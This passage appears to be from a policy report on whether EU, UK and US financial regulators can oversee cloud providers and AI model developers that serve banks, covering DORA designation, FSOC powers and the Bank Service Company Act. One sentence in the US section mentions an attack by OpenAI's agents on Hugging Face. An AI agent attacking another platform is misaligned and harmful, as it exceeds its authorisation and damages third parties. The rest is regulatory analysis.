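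DORA's recitals partly explain how the EU oversees foreign providers. The Lead Overseer deals first with a provider's European subsidiary, can demand information under threat of penalties, and can make cooperation agreements with foreign regulators. The three European Supervisory Authorities reached such an agreement with British regulators in January 2026. The authorities also present their role as persuasion more than command. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the oversight exists "to promote the sound management of ICT risk".

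That answer is fair on information but weak on action. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported in December that the authorities were under pressure to act on big technology companies' poor record of patching security holes. A Lead Overseer could recommend faster patching, but if the company disagreed, the remedy would apply to its customers. PwC Legal (2026) noted in July that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any designated provider. Outsiders might not know about recommendations either, since the public notice covers only providers that reject them.

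### The first 19 providers

The authorities published the list on 18 November 2025. The grouping below is approximate, because several companies belong in more than one row.

| Type | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud, software and enterprise technology | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
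| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion (Digital Realty) |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, London Stock Exchange Group's data business |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM develop AI models, but none of them is mainly a model developer. The EU list is also wider than the British one because it includes telecoms companies and data centres, which other suppliers rely on to provide their services. The authorities have therefore been willing to include companies some way down the supply chain.

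DORA requires a yearly update of the list of critical providers. In early December 2026, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still described the 2025 list as current and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were not on it.

The law on designation seems unlikely to change soon. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would simplify how firms report incidents but is not aimed at the designation test. The Commission must review the designation criteria and the subsidiary rule by 17 January 2028.

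### Whether DORA covers AI models

DORA defines ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users "on an ongoing basis". The definition does not mention AI, but a bank's paid access to a developer's model through a programming interface seems to fit every part of it. The service is digital, runs on the developer's systems, and continues for as long as the bank subscribes. A bank that downloads an open model once and runs it on its own machines is in a different position, because nobody is providing it with an ongoing service.

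Commentators read the text the same way. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises technology suppliers, treats companies that supply frontier models to financial firms as ICT service providers. Middlebrook Governance's *What DORA expects of your AI* reports that BaFin, the German financial supervisor, treated AI as part of ICT risk in its December 2025 guidance, though neither this reading nor Goodwin's binds a court.

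If the definition applies, DORA already affects AI developers through their contracts, even if they are not designated. For a model that supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also provide for an exit period and require the developer to take part in the bank's security tests. A developer's standard online terms would probably not meet these requirements. Goodwin expects banks to examine AI suppliers about as closely as they examine cloud providers.

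The harder case is a model that a bank uses through a designated cloud provider. DORA is more helpful here than the British statute. Its third criterion counts reliance on a provider "directly or indirectly, through subcontracting arrangements". A recital to the Commission's delegated regulation adds that the authorities should also assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate.

Two gaps remain. First, the third criterion enters only at the second step, and the formulas in the first step count firms "to which ICT services are provided by" the supplier, without mentioning subcontractors. The authorities could reasonably include indirect customers, since the recital would have little purpose otherwise, but a developer could contest that. Second, the developer's status depends on how the cloud provider offers the model. If the developer runs the model, the developer looks like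 a subcontractor. If the cloud provider runs its own licensed copy, it could argue that the developer has supplied a product and provides no ongoing service.

Even without designating the developer, the Lead Overseer has some influence through the cloud provider. It can ask what the cloud provider has subcontracted and to whom. It can also recommend against a further subcontract that poses "a clear and serious risk" to financial stability or to financial firms, according to Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer*. That power applies to subcontractors outside the EU that support critical or important functions. Most of the leading AI developers would fit this description if banks came to use their models for such functions. Steven Maijoor, head of supervision at the Dutch central bank, gave the political reason for concern when he said in Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic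 Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) that more AI means more reliance on companies outside Europe.

The European Supervisory Authorities have begun with the providers they already oversee. Their July 2026 statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), reports that they asked relevant CTPPs how they were handling the risks from frontier models. The authorities used the answers to set priorities for 2027 and plan to examine the providers' preparedness that year. The statement puts no new duties on AI developers, and it is mostly about attackers who use AI, with much less on what happens when a bank's own model fails.

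Officials went further at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, indicating that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, Business Quarter reported. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gave a similar account. There was no timetable. Marc Andries, the authorities' joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. The companies may see a commercial advantage in telling banks that a European authority examines them. They can already apply voluntarily, and a developer that applied in December 2026 would be due a decision by June 2027.

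## The United States: proposals to use the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Britain and the EU wrote new laws for suppliers to the financial sector. The United States has not, so people who want its regulators to oversee cloud providers directly have turned to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after a crisis that spread through insurers and investment banks as well as ordinary banks. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) and let it designate companies whose trouble could threaten the financial system. FSOC has never designated a cloud provider or an AI developer, and its current leaders want to make designation harder.

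### FSOC's powers

FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), a designation needs a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary, so the Secretary alone can block one. When every seat is filled, two-thirds means seven votes. Other agencies supervise what FSOC designates, and the consequences depend on which part of the Dodd-Frank Act FSOC used.

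| | Title I: nonbank financial companies | Title VIII: financial market utilities | Title VIII: payment, clearing or settlement activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | The same three agencies |
| What the standards govern | The safety and soundness of the company | How the utility manages risk | How financial institutions carry out the activity |
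| Use by November 2025 | Four companies, none since 2018 | Eight utilities, unchanged since 2012 | None |

The four designated companies were the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, finding it arbitrary and capricious, and FSOC rescinded the other three. The Federal Reserve never finished the special standards it had proposed for the four companies.

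Title VIII looks more promising than Title I as a way to designate suppliers. Most of the 11 factors that FSOC must weigh under Title I concern finances, such as a company's debts and its importance as a lender. The Title VIII factors, listed in the U.S. Code's *Designation of systemic importance*, include the effect that "a disruption" would have on critical markets and financial institutions, which is close to the British test. The procedure is also fairly quick, taking about four months if FSOC doesn't extend the deadlines. A utility has 30 days to request a hearing, and FSOC normally holds it within another 30 days and must decide within 60 days of the hearing. FSOC can waive advance notice in an emergency.

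A designated utility also gains access to Federal Reserve accounts and lending. Designating Amazon's cloud as a utility could therefore let Amazon borrow from the Federal Reserve, which supporters of oversight presumably do not intend.

### Whether a cloud or AI company fits the definitions

Title I applies to companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning those whose financial activities account for at least 85% of their revenue or of their assets, counting their subsidiaries.

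Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion a year, $15 billion of it from banks and insurers. The Federal Reserve's rules treat processing financial data for others as a financial activity, so a regulator reading them broadly might count the whole $15 billion. Even then, only 15% of the company's revenue would be financial, and the share of its assets would probably be similar. An AI developer that sells mostly to programmers, offices and the public fails the test for the same reason. FSOC can reach further when a company has arranged its business to evade the act, but Amazon did not enter retail for that purpose.

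A financial market utility is a person who manages or operates "a multilateral system for the purpose of transferring, clearing, or settling payments", securities or other financial transactions. A cloud provider's purpose is to rent out computing, even though it serves many banks at once and payments cross its machines. If two banks settle a payment through software that runs on Amazon's servers, the operator of the payment system is whoever runs the software. An AI model provider is even further from the definition, because it answers a bank's requests rather than operating a system through which banks pay one another.

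The third option, designating an activity, fits better. Title VIII covers activities that financial institutions carry out "to facilitate the completion of financial transactions". Its examples include the "transmittal and storage of payment instructions", which fairly describes part of what a bank's cloud provider does. Another example is "the management of risks and activities associated with continuing financial transactions", which might cover an AI model that screens payments for fraud. A model that summarises loan files would be much harder to fit under Title VIII.

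A financial institution has to carry out the activity, but Title VIII defines the term broadly. It includes any company "engaged in activities that are financial in nature", with no 85% threshold. Processing financial data counts as a financial activity, so a cloud provider that does it for banks could qualify, even though it would fall far short of the Title I test. This is probably the best legal argument for designation, and it could also apply to some AI model providers.

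FSOC's reading of the statute could still fail in court. A cloud provider would argue that the bank processes the data while the provider only supplies the machines, and that Congress would hardly have used a list of examples to put Amazon under the Federal Reserve's oversight. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so FSOC would have to persuade them that its reading was the best one.

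FSOC could avoid the dispute by designating the activity and applying the standards only to the banks that carry it out. The standards might, for instance, require banks to have a backup for payment instructions outside their main cloud. But the supplier would remain outside direct oversight.

When another company performs a service integral to a designated utility, Title VIII also lets the utility's supervisor examine that service as if the utility performed it itself. CME Group, whose Chicago exchange is one of the eight utilities, agreed in 2021 to move its systems to Google's cloud. The CFTC may therefore already be able to examine Google's cloud, but only the part that is integral to CME.

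### Proposals since 2019

In August 2019 two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, asking FSOC to consider designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as financial market utilities. A month earlier Capital One had disclosed the theft of data on about 100 million Americans, which the bank had stored on Amazon's cloud. The theft showed how much a large bank kept with one supplier, but it was an awkward argument for overseeing Amazon because the hacker exploited a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. The letter also relied on the utility definition, the weaker of the two options in Title VIII.

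Fourteen organisations again called for designation in a 2021 letter. Rohit Chopra, who had a vote on FSOC as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under President Biden, later said that the council was evaluating its power over payment activities. That was the more promising option legally, but FSOC did not designate any activity.

None of these proposals was about AI models, and nobody appears to have publicly asked FSOC to designate a named AI developer. The closest was a bipartisan Senate bill that, according to FedFin's *AI Financial Risk, Rules*, would have required FSOC to quickly study AI's risks to financial stability, then act on its conclusions through designation and the work of other agencies. This seems to be the bill that Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in December 2023, which did not become law. It would not have changed the definitions, so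 FSOC would have faced the same legal obstacles after its study.

More recent letters from Congress concern AI companies as borrowers. In November 2025, a letter from the Office of Rep. Foster (2025) asked FSOC to convene a working group on the boom in AI investment. A January letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), warned that AI companies unable to service their debts could cause "destabilizing losses" at financial institutions. This risk is separate from dependence on AI companies' services, because a developer could default while its models kept running, or have a week-long outage while it had ample cash.

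The administration has been considering a different overseer, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (July 2026). The plan is inspired by FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, which works under federal supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts Bessent among the idea's supporters. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), Graham Steele, who was an assistant secretary at the Treasury under Biden, accepts a limited role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

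A body of this kind could oversee AI developers that FSOC can't. But it would vet models for safety, and a model that passes every safety test can still have an outage when many payments are due, such as on payday.

State officials want Congress to act. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general warned that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. Their letter followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), they said any federal law must include:

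- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in model safety;
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
- safety infrastructure, and leaders who can make critical safety decisions without regard to profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no override of state laws, and full authority for states to enforce the federal protections.

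The announcement doesn't mention FSOC or designation. Its demands would apply to a developer whether or not it sold anything to a bank. Publishing findings after incidents would help banks that share a supplier, but the demands don't address backups, recovery times or an orderly exit.

### The 2026 proposal to make designation rarer

FSOC's priorities have moved away from designation. In his opening letter to FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), which the council's members approved on 11 December 2025, Bessent announces no designations and argues that financial stability depends on economic growth and economic security. But he promises work to prepare for "disruptions at critical service providers". He also announces an AI working group, which will monitor risks to stability and look for rules that impede responsible adoption of the technology.

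On 25 March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose new guidance on designating companies under Title I. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, describes it as largely a return to the guidance of 2019, which the Biden administration had replaced in 2023. FSOC would first look for risky activities and ask the existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, and would then have to:

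1. assess how likely the company is to fall into serious financial distress;
2. give the company or its regulators a chance to fix the problem, normally within 180 days;
3. find that the expected benefits of designation justify the costs, including effects on economic growth and security.

The definition of a threat would also become stricter, requiring the potential for "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy".

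Nearly all cloud and AI companies fall outside the Title I definition anyway, so this would matter less to them than it first appears. The proposal's approach would still make action against them less likely, because it involves asking existing regulators to deal with a risk, which works when a regulator has authority over the company. If no financial regulator does, FSOC can consider recommending a law to Congress under the proposal, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not acted on any of FSOC's recommendations so far.

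The proposal still lists concentration as a vulnerability, including the risk that customers could not replace an important service in time if its provider withdrew. Cloud providers fit that description well. But the proposal also lists "impediments to economic growth and economic security", so FSOC could treat burdensome regulation as a risk to stability. A Treasury Secretary who takes that view can also veto designations under Title VIII.

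In *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, applauded the proposal. Consumer and environmental groups opposed it. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability to Address Systemic Risk* argues that it would erode FSOC's authority over insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity firms. Neither side focused on technology suppliers.

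On 15 July, FSOC was still working "toward finalizing" the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its 29 September meeting, it approved a budget and some minutes but did not vote on the guidance or on any designation (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform*, 2026). There was no sign of a final version by early December.

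FSOC had made no designations even under the more permissive guidance of 2023. The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a council of federal inspectors general, found that FSOC's committee on such designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. FSOC explained that it had identified no company for the committee to consider.

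### The Bank Service Company Act

Federal bank regulators can already oversee banks' suppliers without designating them. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they may regulate and examine services that another company performs for a bank "to the same extent as if" the bank performed them itself. The act covers bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and "similar functions". Regulators apply it to data processing, including in the cloud, and it would probably also cover an AI model that scores loans or checks payments.

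Banks must tell their regulator about a new service contract within 30 days. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly examine some of the largest shared suppliers and can give the results to the banks that use those suppliers. In 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to review its cloud business.

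The agencies have also used the act to make a rule that binds suppliers directly. Since 2022, suppliers have had to notify their bank customers as soon as possible of any incident that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, a covered service for at least four hours. The Amazon outage of October 2025 seems to have required notice to any bank that lost a covered service for that long.

There are strong practical reasons to rely on this act. Regulators can use it without a two-thirds vote and without arguing that Amazon is a financial institution. It applies based on the service provided, so it can reach a small software company as easily as a large one, and it doesn't give anyone access to central bank lending. Regulators could start examining an AI model provider as soon as banks used its models for work the act covers.

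Supporters of designation can reply that Congress wrote the Bank Service Company Act to protect individual banks, not the financial system as a whole. The act does not cover suppliers that serve only insurers or brokers, and the credit union regulator lost a similar power more than 20 years ago. Examination reports are confidential, and the United States, unlike Britain, has no rulebook that sets recovery or testing standards for the most important suppliers.

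The agencies could fix some of this under existing law by examining more suppliers and writing clearer standards. On AI they seem to be doing the opposite. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. An examiner who visited an AI developer would have the legal right to ask questions but few specific standards for judging the answers.

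The act may apply to a model built into another company's product, because it covers services that a bank "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise". But the bank's notice of its new contract might name only the company that sold the product.
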